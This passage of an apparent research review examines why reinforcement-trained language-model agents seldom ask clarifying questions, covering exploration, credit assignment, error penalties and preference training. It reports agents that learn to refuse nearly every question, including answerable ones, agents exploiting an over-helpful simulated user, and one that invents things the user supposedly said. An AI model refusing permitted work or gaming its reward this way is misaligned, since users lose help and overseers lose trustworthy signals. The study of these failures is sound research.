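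Rewarding questions directly doesn't always make a model ask more of them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, attached a separate question-asking model to an agent on tau-bench. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. The trained model intervened 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%.

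The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar project in which developers made precise instructions vague and trained an agent on them with GRPO. The agent learned to ask only when necessary, but the training optimised proactivity and personalisation as well as task success.

### How realistic the replies are

Even where asking raises the reward in training, the developers chose by how much. In the reference game *a* is 1, the reply is always correct, and the penalty for asking is a number in a configuration file. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that real users can be vague or wrong. Users also take time to answer, and some never do.

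Simulated users can be too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that when the simulator revealed the goal in response to generic questions, the model learned to exploit this instead of learning to ask good ones. They switched to a stricter simulator that gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. An over-helpful simulator inflates *p1* for any question, so an agent trained with one may learn to ask habitually and then get much less information from real people.

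Tests with simulated users can also understate how well a model does with people. Qian and colleagues' trained models did better in two guessing games when people replaced the simulated user. In one game, the smaller model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, had mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people gave hints. But those people were playing a cooperative game, which is different from being interrupted at work.

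An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested one agent trained with UserRL with several newer models playing the user. In the environment where the agent asks clarifying questions about a vague request, it scored 1.75 with GPT-5.6 as the user and 1.46 with Kimi-K3. In a persuasion environment, it scored 45% with GPT-5.6 and 9% with Kimi-K3. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real people on tau-bench, keeping the agent and the reward the same.

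For coding agents the larger problem is that *a* is usually 0, because most of their training environments have no user. Zhou and colleagues showed that one can be added for short functions, but every reply requires another call to a language model. Qian and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter open model as the user in training because stronger models cost too much. The simulated user must also know the missing detail. Repository tasks usually come with a reference patch that could supply it, provided the simulated user doesn't reveal the solution along with that detail.

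Adding users to a few environments might not be enough. Suppose that one export task in twenty has a user who replies, and that the agent can't tell which. Then *a* is 0.05 and the expected gain from asking is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so with a penalty of 0.05 per question, asking loses reward on average. If the agent can tell, for instance because only those tasks offer a tool for asking questions, it can learn to ask there and guess everywhere else. That policy suits the training reward, but it would help a real user only if the product offered the same tool. Even a reply rate well above the threshold doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask, since in at least one experiment a model with a user ready to reply still rarely asked.

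## The case that training fails to find the behaviour that pays

An agent may not learn to ask even when the user replies and asking gets more reward on average, because reinforcement learning only changes how often a model repeats things it has already tried. If the model never asks, the problem is *exploration*, which means trying behaviour it doesn't yet favour. If it asks now and then, the problem is *credit assignment*, which means working out that the question, and not some other step, led to a good result.

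### Questions that training never samples

In the export task, whether training teaches the model to ask depends largely on how often it asks at the start. Suppose the user always replies, so that an attempt with a question succeeds 90% of the time and a guess 40%, and ignore the small penalty per question. GRPO samples eight attempts. If one asks and seven guess, the attempt with the question gets an average advantage of about +0.9 per token and each guess gets about −0.13, which strongly favours asking. But if the model asks in only one attempt out of a thousand, more than 99% of groups contain no question. GRPO then compares guesses only with other guesses, and the update carries no information about asking. If the model asks in one attempt out of ten, 57% of groups contain a question, and the same reward could quickly teach it to ask more often.

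Some evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly sharpens existing habits. In the run that *What Broke & Why* documents, the model's accuracy on its first attempt rose by about two points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model became more reliable at choosing its best approach but had slightly fewer approaches to choose from. Such a run could easily lose behaviour as rare as asking a clarifying question.

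Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran into the exploration problem in *Bench2Robust*, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on customer-service tasks in which tools time out, return errors or stay blocked. Depending on the task, the agent should retry, switch to another tool, or escalate when neither can work. The untrained model rarely recovered successfully, so the reward had too little to reinforce. During training, they therefore put hints in the prompt, such as which tool can replace which and how often recovery had worked before. They also gave partial credit for correct steps, because without it, all attempts at the same task got the same score in 38% of the training tasks.

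With the hints removed after training, the model succeeded on 26.4% of held-out tasks with failing tools, up from 20.1%. The untrained model reached 36.9% with the hints in its prompt, so telling the model what to try helped more than training it. Chen and colleagues didn't reward escalating because they feared that doing so would teach agents to stop too early, so they don't claim that the reward taught their agent to escalate.

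### An experiment with a user who always replies

The best evidence on clarifying questions is an ablation in a September 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, who trained a model repeatedly, leaving out part of the training recipe each time. The full recipe, CIGAsk, first trains Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations, then uses up to 300 steps of GRPO with five attempts per question. The test set has 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, about 16% of them ambiguous, and GPT-4o simulates the user.

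The basic reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1, so it depends only on the outcome but isn't binary. CIGAsk adds two more rewards. The first is for *when* to ask. On an ambiguous query, the model gets +0.3 for asking and −0.3 for not asking, and on a clear query it gets −0.3 for asking and nothing for answering directly. The second is for *how* to ask, and is proportional to how much the user's reply changes the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the right answer.

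| Training | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Plus the answer reward | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus the answer reward and the useful-reply reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus the answer reward and the when-to-ask bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Plus all three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The last column measures the same thing as the answer reward. The model trained with the when-to-ask bonus scores 0.744 on it, and the model trained on the answer reward alone scores 0.683. So a policy that asked many more questions earned more answer reward, and 300 steps of training on the answer reward alone didn't produce it.

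A complete absence of questions can't be the explanation, because the bonus also works only on questions the model happens to ask. If all five attempts at an ambiguous query answer directly, all five lose 0.3 and the comparison between them stays the same. The bonus made the signal much larger by putting an attempt that asks 0.6 ahead of one that doesn't, however the conversation ends. The answer reward rises only if the question draws out the missing fact and the model then uses it, which often didn't happen. In the run without the bonus, the failure rate among the model's questions roughly doubled, usually because the model answered its own question in the same turn or just restated the query. A model that asks badly gains little from asking, so the reward does little to make it ask more and improve its questions.

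The 8.7% figure needs some caution because it comes from a single random seed, and longer training might have raised it. Li and colleagues also list a penalty of 0.3 for malformed questions among their training settings, but don't state whether it stayed on in the ablation. If it did, the run on "answer reward alone" also penalised malformed early questions, and a pure answer reward might produce more asking than 8.7%. In the paper's smaller experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter model, the "outcome-only" variant drops the useful-reply reward but keeps the when-to-ask bonus. That variant learned to ask about as often as the model trained on the full reward, but because it kept the bonus, this isn't evidence that outcome rewards teach asking.

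The full recipe makes the model ask too often. It asks about 26% of clear queries, and because most queries are clear, roughly three in five of its questions are unnecessary. This seems to depend on the starting model, because Gemma-2-9B trained with the same recipe asked about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. The quality of the simulated user's replies also matters. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the trained model ended up asking about 46.2% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulator's reply matched the user's real intent only once.

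Berant and colleagues made more progress on the same dataset without rewarding the model for asking questions. But their model already asked sometimes, and sampling so many conversations per query provided much of the exploration.

### One score for a whole attempt

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small puzzle to show how a shared score misplaces credit. An agent looks for a red cylinder under one of four cups and can lift one cup at a time. Suppose two attempts both lift cups 1 and 3 without finding it, then guess between the remaining two, one naming cup 4 and the other cup 2. If the cylinder is under cup 4, GRPO gives every step of the lucky attempt +1 and every step of the unlucky one −1, so identical lifts get opposite credit. The lucky guess also gets as much credit as an answer given after a third lift would.

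Over enough episodes, these errors should largely cancel. Identical lifts get positive credit about as often as negative. An agent that lifts a third cup is right every time, while one that guesses is right half the time. The shared score adds noise without pushing training in the wrong direction, so training needs many more attempts to find the better behaviour, and it may not get them. Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models and tested them on three benchmarks. With a reward for the final answer, both GRPO and PPO, an older method that also trains a critic, left the agents less accurate on average than before training. That reward also shrank as the episode went on, which slightly favours answering early.

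Their alternative uses the puzzle's rules, which are built into the simulator. At each step the simulator computes which answers the evidence still allows, and the reward scores the agent's action against those answers, regardless of which cup holds the cylinder. Training with this reward improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1% on average. The agent has to choose between getting more information and committing now, as it would when deciding whether to ask a person, although lifting a cup isn't the same as asking.

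Credit is harder to assign when a task needs several questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) study assistants that ask users about their preferences before answering. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the number of samples an agent needs to learn from a final reward alone grows exponentially with the number of questions. In their experiments, the assistant picks five questions from 15 topics, which allows 360,360 different sequences.

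Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested whether its next question depended on the user's previous reply. When two users gave different replies to the same question, the model changed its next question in only 0% to 28% of cases. A statistical model with about 12,000 parameters, trained on complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together, did so in 39% to 62% of cases. The GRPO model had mostly learned to ask a fixed list of questions. When the researchers tried a more talkative simulated user, the trained model made up things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user responded as if it had said them.

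The exponential result is a worst case. A language model is already somewhat more likely to ask sensible questions than arbitrary ones, and the export task needs only one question. The tasks that Trinh and colleagues built have three to five gaps each, so they are closer to the worst case.

A reward at the end of the episode can work when the environment prompts the model to explore. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that helps people generate images. They hid some of the details in detailed image descriptions and rewarded the model for the share of hidden details that its final description recovered. A separate prompt tells the model to ask the user a question, so its attempts contain questions that can be compared using the reward. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions,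 people using the trained assistant got images that matched the target better, with fewer questions and in less time.

Other developers reward questions directly. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a list of what each query is missing. Before the last turn, a question earns 1.0 if it covers everything on the list, 0.8 if it covers part of it, and −0.8 if it covers nothing. An answer before the last turn loses 2 points. With this reward the model doesn't have to discover that questions help, but developers must know in advance what each query lacks. The penalty for an early answer also assumes that the query needed a question.

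### The threshold that an error penalty sets

Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by teaching a model to refuse. The risk comes from a popular remedy for guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors, giving abstention zero or partial credit, and telling the model what the stakes are. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs w points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

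p × 1 − (1 − p) × w = (1 + w)p − w

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

p > w / (1 + w)

The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when w = 1, 75% when w = 3, or 90% when w = 9. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In the export task, a guess that succeeds 40% of the time is worth −0.2 when w = 1, so ending the episode with a question, which earns 0, is better. Asking is better than guessing for any w above two-thirds, even if nobody replies.

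Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses w = 1 in its AA-Omniscience benchmark of factual knowledge. When the benchmark launched, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, so nearly all of them gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. *Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) had earlier used different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and "no answer" in a system that looks up answers in a database of linked facts, because rewarding "no answer" as much as a right answer taught the system to give "no answer" every time.

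### How a penalty can silence a model

An ideal test-taker would follow the threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained by gradient steps can instead drift towards refusing every question, including those it can solve.

In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer or refuse, and it answers with probability s. Each training step changes its inclination to answer a given question in proportion to

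s(1 − s) × [(1 + w)p − w − β × d]

The expression (1 + w)p − w is the expected score for answering, as above. The last term is the *anchor*, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Here d is how far the inclination has moved from where it started, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the model had a separate inclination for each question, training would end up close to Chow's rule. But a model uses largely the same parameters for every question, so training it to refuse one question also makes it more likely to refuse others. Suppose w is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and the model has a 25% chance of being right on four-fifths of its training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Weighted by how common the questions are, the push towards refusing is about 17 times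 as strong as the push towards answering. The model therefore becomes less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones.

The anchor is meant to stop this, but its pull weakens along with the reward's as the model stops answering, because the factor s(1 − s) multiplies both. The factor is 0.25 at s = 50% and about 0.001 at s = 0.1%. The anchor's penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, it is about 2.1 × β. With β at 0.05, which is high for this kind of training, that is roughly 0.1 points per question, while answering everything in the example above loses about 2.4 points per question.

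The training curve hides the problem because the average reward starts below zero and climbs towards it as the model answers less, which looks like improvement. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, questions share parameters, and refusing is a separate action.

GRPO adds a distortion of its own when answers are already rare. Suppose only one of eight attempts answers and the other seven refuse. If the answer is wrong and w is 1, the scores are −1 and seven zeros, and GRPO's normalisation turns the −1 into −2.65. If w is 9, the raw score is −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so the answer still gets −2.65. A right answer gets +2.65. Any penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%. With w = 4.5, GRPO would then push the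 model to answer questions where its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, although the scoring rule gives those answers a negative expected value. When the model answers more often, the size of the penalty still counts, and for questions in that range the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group. The group size then determines how often the model answers them, and the penalty hardly matters.

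### The live tests and a repair

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. Four-fifths of the training questions were hard ones, which the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest were easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The researchers then tracked 500 held-out easy questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering these was 1.000 before training and fell below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. These runs didn't use GRPO's normalisation, so the collapse doesn't depend on it.

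A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near one answer in ten thousand for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, as the theory predicts it eventually should, but few developers would let a run continue that long.

Their fix is to remove refusal from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence between 0 and 1. It earns 2 points for a right answer, plus a confidence score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence matches the true chance of being right. The threshold applies only when people use the model, and the system withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. The reward for being right has to outweigh the confidence score. With the confidence score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 gets 1, so a model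 could raise its score by giving wrong answers.

With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence cleared the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended at 98% and 94%. The confidence came from a small component that reads the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues haven't tested confidence that a model states in words.

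They designed the training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to commit to answering or refusing with its first word. They acknowledge that other researchers have trained models with w = 1 and reduced hallucination without runaway refusal, probably on easier mixes of questions. So the collapse is a risk under particular conditions, which a developer can check for before training. The repair also teaches an agent to report its confidence but gives it no practice in asking. If the agent reports low confidence in CSV, the product can consult the user at that point.

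### A refusal reward of 0.05

*To Answer or to Abstain* describes an agent that learned to refuse almost every question, even though wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and a refusal earned a small fixed amount. The agent also earned separate rewards for its citations. When refusals earned nothing, the agent got 49.3% of its test questions right and refused 1.7%. When they earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% and got none right.

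This makes little sense in terms of expected reward, because an agent that always refuses earns 0.05 per question, a tenth of what the other agent earned by answering. The researchers attribute it to laziness, since refusing is much easier than a search with many steps. Normalisation probably contributed too. Early in training, all 16 attempts at a question may fail to find the answer, which makes 0.05 the best score in the group. If half the attempts refuse and half answer wrongly, GRPO gives the refusals +1 and the wrong answers −1, the same values as if the refusals had earned a full point. The researchers had also removed the anchor to the original model.

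The same kind of reward did much less damage when they first fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 successful searches from a stronger model. A refusal reward of 0.2 then led the agent to refuse 23.9% of questions, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%. Their own method varies the refusal reward by question and lowers it when the agent refuses too often. At its best setting, accuracy was 52.9%, and 66.2% of the answers the agent gave were right, up from 55.9%.

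### How well payoffs predict what a model learns

These experiments don't challenge the exam argument's arithmetic, but they weaken its last step, the inference that a model will learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Two models trained with the same rewards can learn different behaviour. In another experiment with the search agent, the researchers made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, a technique also used in mathematics training, and gave full credit for refusing those. The agent that started from scratch ended up refusing 52.2% of its test questions, while the one that started from the successful searches refused 1.8%.

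Almost every attempt by an untrained agent already contains guesses, so a reward that favours guessing takes effect from the first step. In the *KARL* pilot, abstention disappeared early in training, as we would predict from the payoffs. A reward that favours asking can't reinforce it until the agent asks questions, and the early questions may be too poor to be rewarded. We should therefore trust predictions based on the payoffs more when they favour guessing than when they favour asking.

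If an agent never asks, we therefore learn little about its reward, because it may have trained in an environment where asking earned more reward and never discovered this. A more informative experiment would start with a model that already asks in, say, half of its attempts, and train it on the outcome-only reward with a user who replies. If the model stops asking, the reward probably discourages questions. If it keeps asking or asks more, the shortage of questions came from the starting point. The reference game is the closest existing test, since its models began with good habits and kept them in four of the five GRPO runs.

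## The case that earlier training and weak judgement matter more

Many models rarely ask questions even before outcome training begins, which an outcome-only reward can't explain. Other researchers look for the cause in the text a model learned from, people's ratings of its replies, developers' instructions, or the model's ability to notice that something is missing. If they are right, models that never had outcome training should also ask too few questions, and changing the reward should only partly fix the problem.

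### What pretraining leaves behind

About half of the theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concerns errors that arise before any reward. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. Suppose half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has had pretraining only, errs about twice as often as its judge or more:

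error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (valid answers ÷ plausible wrong answers) − δ

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the judge's threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. So if the judge gets 10% of statements wrong and δ is near zero, the base model should produce errors at least 19% of the time.

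Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so no model can reliably judge claims about the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of the share missing from the text altogether.

A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly. In the proof, "I don't know" appears in that text at a fixed rate for each question, and the rate depends on the people who wrote it. People who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it. A model can therefore learn how often writers say they don't know something without learning to say so when it doesn't know the answer itself.

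The proof covers false facts but not missing requirements. By analogy, a model that imitates public code would start by writing an export, because public code contains many finished exports and probably few of the conversations in which somebody settled the format.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, count against putting too much blame on pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, the model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right, and afterwards they no longer did. Pretraining had therefore left a usable measure of uncertainty, which later training damaged. That later training relied mainly on human preferences, so the result isn't evidence about test-based rewards.

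Rewarding a model for asking questions wouldn't immediately remove the effect of pretraining, since a reward can only reinforce what the model already tries. But it can move the model away from its starting point, as the experiment by Berant and colleagues on financial questions showed. I therefore think pretraining is one reason models rarely ask at the start, which is compatible with the claim that rewards shape what happens next.

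### Raters who see one reply

After pretraining, developers usually train chat models on preferences. A rater compares two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, argue that this undervalues questions. The rater judges the reply before anyone has answered it, so a finished CSV export looks more helpful than "Which format do you want?", which seems to delay the work. The rater also isn't the user, so may not realise that CSV is the wrong choice.

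Herlihy and colleagues classified 600 requests from a public collection of chat logs and found that more than 23% lacked critical information. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly or hedged across many possibilities. They then simulated users who wanted film recommendations. A reply that asked up to three questions had no value at the first turn, but the recommendations that followed the user's answer fitted the user's wishes better than those in a direct reply, especially when the request had been very vague. These results show that GPT-4 could have been more useful if it had asked. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a conjecture that the raters caused this behaviour.

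Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a remedy. They simulated users who had different meanings in mind for the same question, let each of them reply to the model's clarifying question, and labelled the question by whether the model's next answer was right for that user. If a direct answer did equally well, the label favoured the direct answer. They fine-tuned three small models on examples of both behaviours and then trained them on these labels:

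| Base model | Asks before preference training | Asks after | Answer score before | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

So preference training can increase asking when responses are judged after the user replies. Zhang and colleagues also compared their labels with those of an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single responses. In this comparison, the labels only decided which clarifying question was better. The single-response labels changed the three models' answer scores by +2.4, −0.6 and +0.7 points, while the labels based on the next turn raised them by 5 to 7 points. This is good evidence that judgements of single responses are bad at picking useful questions, but it doesn't test whether they favour answers over questions.

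Some preference data lean against asking questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted questions in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset that developers have used to train open models. A question appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The count includes every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like more detail?"

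Showing raters the completed conversation would fix the timing, but it introduces a different bias. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. This group reported more satisfaction and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendation and accepted it unchanged more often, even when it broke a requirement in their instructions. They were more likely to miss a violation in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Raters like these would credit a question for the reply it led to, and give it some extra credit for making them feel heard. Zhang and colleagues' labels avoid this bias because they are based on whether the final answer matches a known one.

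The preference account is closely related to the exam argument because in both, the agent is scored before the user replies. A rater may like a good question, but hidden tests give no credit for one, so we should expect preference training to discourage questions less than test-based training without a user does. If developers delay the score until the user has replied, both incentives to guess weaken.

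### Instructions to keep going

Developers can also tell an agent not to ask. In a cheat sheet on coding with GPT-5, OpenAI offered an example prompt that includes "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent was to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. However, OpenAI (2025) guidance on avoiding overconfident answers recommended responding to ambiguous requests by asking one to three precise questions or setting out two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. The personality prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* instructs the model to favour progress when a request is clear enough to attempt, and to ask questions only when missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk.

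In 2026, OpenAI's models became more willing to ask, and the company changed its advice to match. *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as "more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions". The guide warns that the model may therefore stop when the user expected it to continue, and supplies prompts that "bias towards action". One tells the model to finish all the work it already has permission for before it asks anything, so that the user approves a concrete result.

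The newest guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, has a similar prompt for unsupervised work. The agent should stop to clarify only before irreversible actions, or if the scope changes significantly, it is blocked, or the user has to make a decision. When details are merely unclear, another prompt instructs it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. This agent would probably guess CSV for the export and tell the user at the end. The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, which makes asking less disruptive for both the agent and the user.

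These instructions would still suppress questions in a model that had learned to ask through rewards. They are also the easiest cause to separate from the reward, because a developer can run the same model with and without the instruction. If the questions return without the instruction, training hadn't removed them. Measurements of a finished product mix the model's habits with the effects of its developer's prompt. OpenAI's guides also suggest that companies can train a frontier model to ask more than its predecessor did, though OpenAI doesn't describe the rewards it used.

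Telling a model to ask questions makes it ask more, but not always in the right places. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play the supporter in emotional-support conversations, then added a prompt telling it to clarify and follow up. Its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, compared with 27.9% for human supporters. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, but they were no better than chance at matching the places where people had clarified.

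### Noticing the gap

An agent that doesn't realise the format is missing can't ask about it, however large the reward. But several findings suggest that models often notice more than they show. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but the clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie think the models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

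The ten models were all older ones without reasoning training, the newest being GPT-4.1. Their recognition of ambiguous questions was less impressive than it sounds, because several of them also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and recognised at most about a quarter of the ambiguous ones. The untrained model in the shopping game also had trouble judging when to ask, and asked more often when it didn't need to.

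Poor judgement of this kind reduces the reward a model can gain by asking. Suppose one request in ten is missing something, and a model flags 70% of those along with 50% of the complete ones. If it asks about every request it flags, it will ask 7 useful questions and 45 unnecessary ones per 100 requests. With the numbers from the export example, each useful question gains 0.45 and each unnecessary one loses 0.05, for a total of +0.9. A model with perfect judgement would gain 4.5. If the penalty per question doubled to 0.10, the weaker model would lose 1.7 and would do better never to ask. A model with poor judgement can therefore score higher by guessing, even when a user always replies.

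*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap between noticing and acting in ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, the paper compares its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference predicts whether the model then answers or abstains in 97.6% of cases. It also favours answering more strongly for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. Yet it still favours answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

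The study traced the model's decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically around 5% of the total. Those that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read these components separately made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. Some of the model's information about whether a question can be answered is therefore lost when the components' contributions are added together.

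This weakens the claim that models simply fail to notice, at least for questions that have no answer. But it doesn't show where the tendency to answer came from. Pretraining, preference training or a reward that favours guessing could each have strengthened that tendency while leaving the signal intact. Repeating the measurement before and after outcome training would help. If the signal stays the same and the tendency to answer grows, the reward is changing how the model acts when it is uncertain. If the signal was weak all along, the problem is the model's judgement.

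Better incentives don't necessarily fix judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on whether its questions led to right answers. Afterwards, its choices between asking and answering agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. The model did learn something about its own abilities. It became better at answering directly when its direct answer would be right, and less likely to ask when it couldn't have used the reply.

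### Models that no outcome reward has trained

The cleanest comparison comes from a model whose training after pretraining is public. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then trained it on the UltraFeedback preferences, testing it along the way on the emotional-support conversations. Neither stage used a test-based reward.

| | Clarifying questions (% of messages) | Follow-up questions (% of messages) |
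|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05 | 27.9 |
| Mistral after example conversations | 0.47 | 20.0 |
| Mistral after preference training | 0.93 | 16.0 |

Before the model had trained on any preferences or test results, it asked clarifying questions less than a sixth as often as people did. Preference training then reduced follow-up questions and, as it went on, made the model's clarifications match the human ones less well. Clarifications didn't become rarer, and their rise from 0.47% to 0.93% was within the margin of error. This experiment therefore suggests that most of the shortage of clarifying questions comes from pretraining or the example conversations, and that raters play a smaller part than the theory implies.

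Chat logs from deployed products show a similar pattern. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations from two services built on OpenAI models. The assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, while users had to clarify in 6% of theirs. One of the two datasets, WildChat, predates OpenAI's first reasoning models. But people who played the assistant in a separate collection of booking conversations also clarified only 2% of the time. Their tasks were more tightly defined, so the comparison isn't exact, but it means a low rate alone doesn't prove that a model asks too little.

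To deal with this, they built a benchmark of 1,740 real prompts, some of which a trained forecaster had flagged as likely to need clarification or a follow-up. On those, the models took the appropriate step 2.22% of the time. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini both scored 25.26% overall. If outcome training were the main cause of the shortage, we might expect a reasoning model to do worse. However, GPT-4o already asked so rarely that o3-mini could hardly have asked less, and the forecaster was only modestly better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is chance). The tie is therefore weak evidence against outcome training as the main cause, and stronger evidence that the shortage existed without it.

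Results also depend heavily on the setting. *Knowing but Not Showing* includes GPT-4.1 among the models that almost always answer directly, but in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that penalizes each turn, GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible reward and only Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower regret. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, usually worked out what the user meant, but it used so many turns that its total reward was strongly negative, so reasoning training evidently doesn't always leave a model unwilling to ask. GPT-4.1 asks readily when the conversation calls for it, so neither missing ability nor a habit fixed in pretraining can fully explain its direct answers in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

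## Does outcome training stop reasoning models from admitting that information is missing?

Many models ask too few questions even before they are trained with test-based rewards, so a low rate of asking in a finished model doesn't show how much outcome training contributed. To isolate its effect, researchers have to test the same model before and after that training. This is fairly easy in mathematics, because a program can check the answers and deleting one fact can make a problem unsolvable.

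### The same models before and after

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on 40,007 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. The training used PPO for 200 steps of 1,024 attempts each, about five passes through the problems. A right answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply always received 0.

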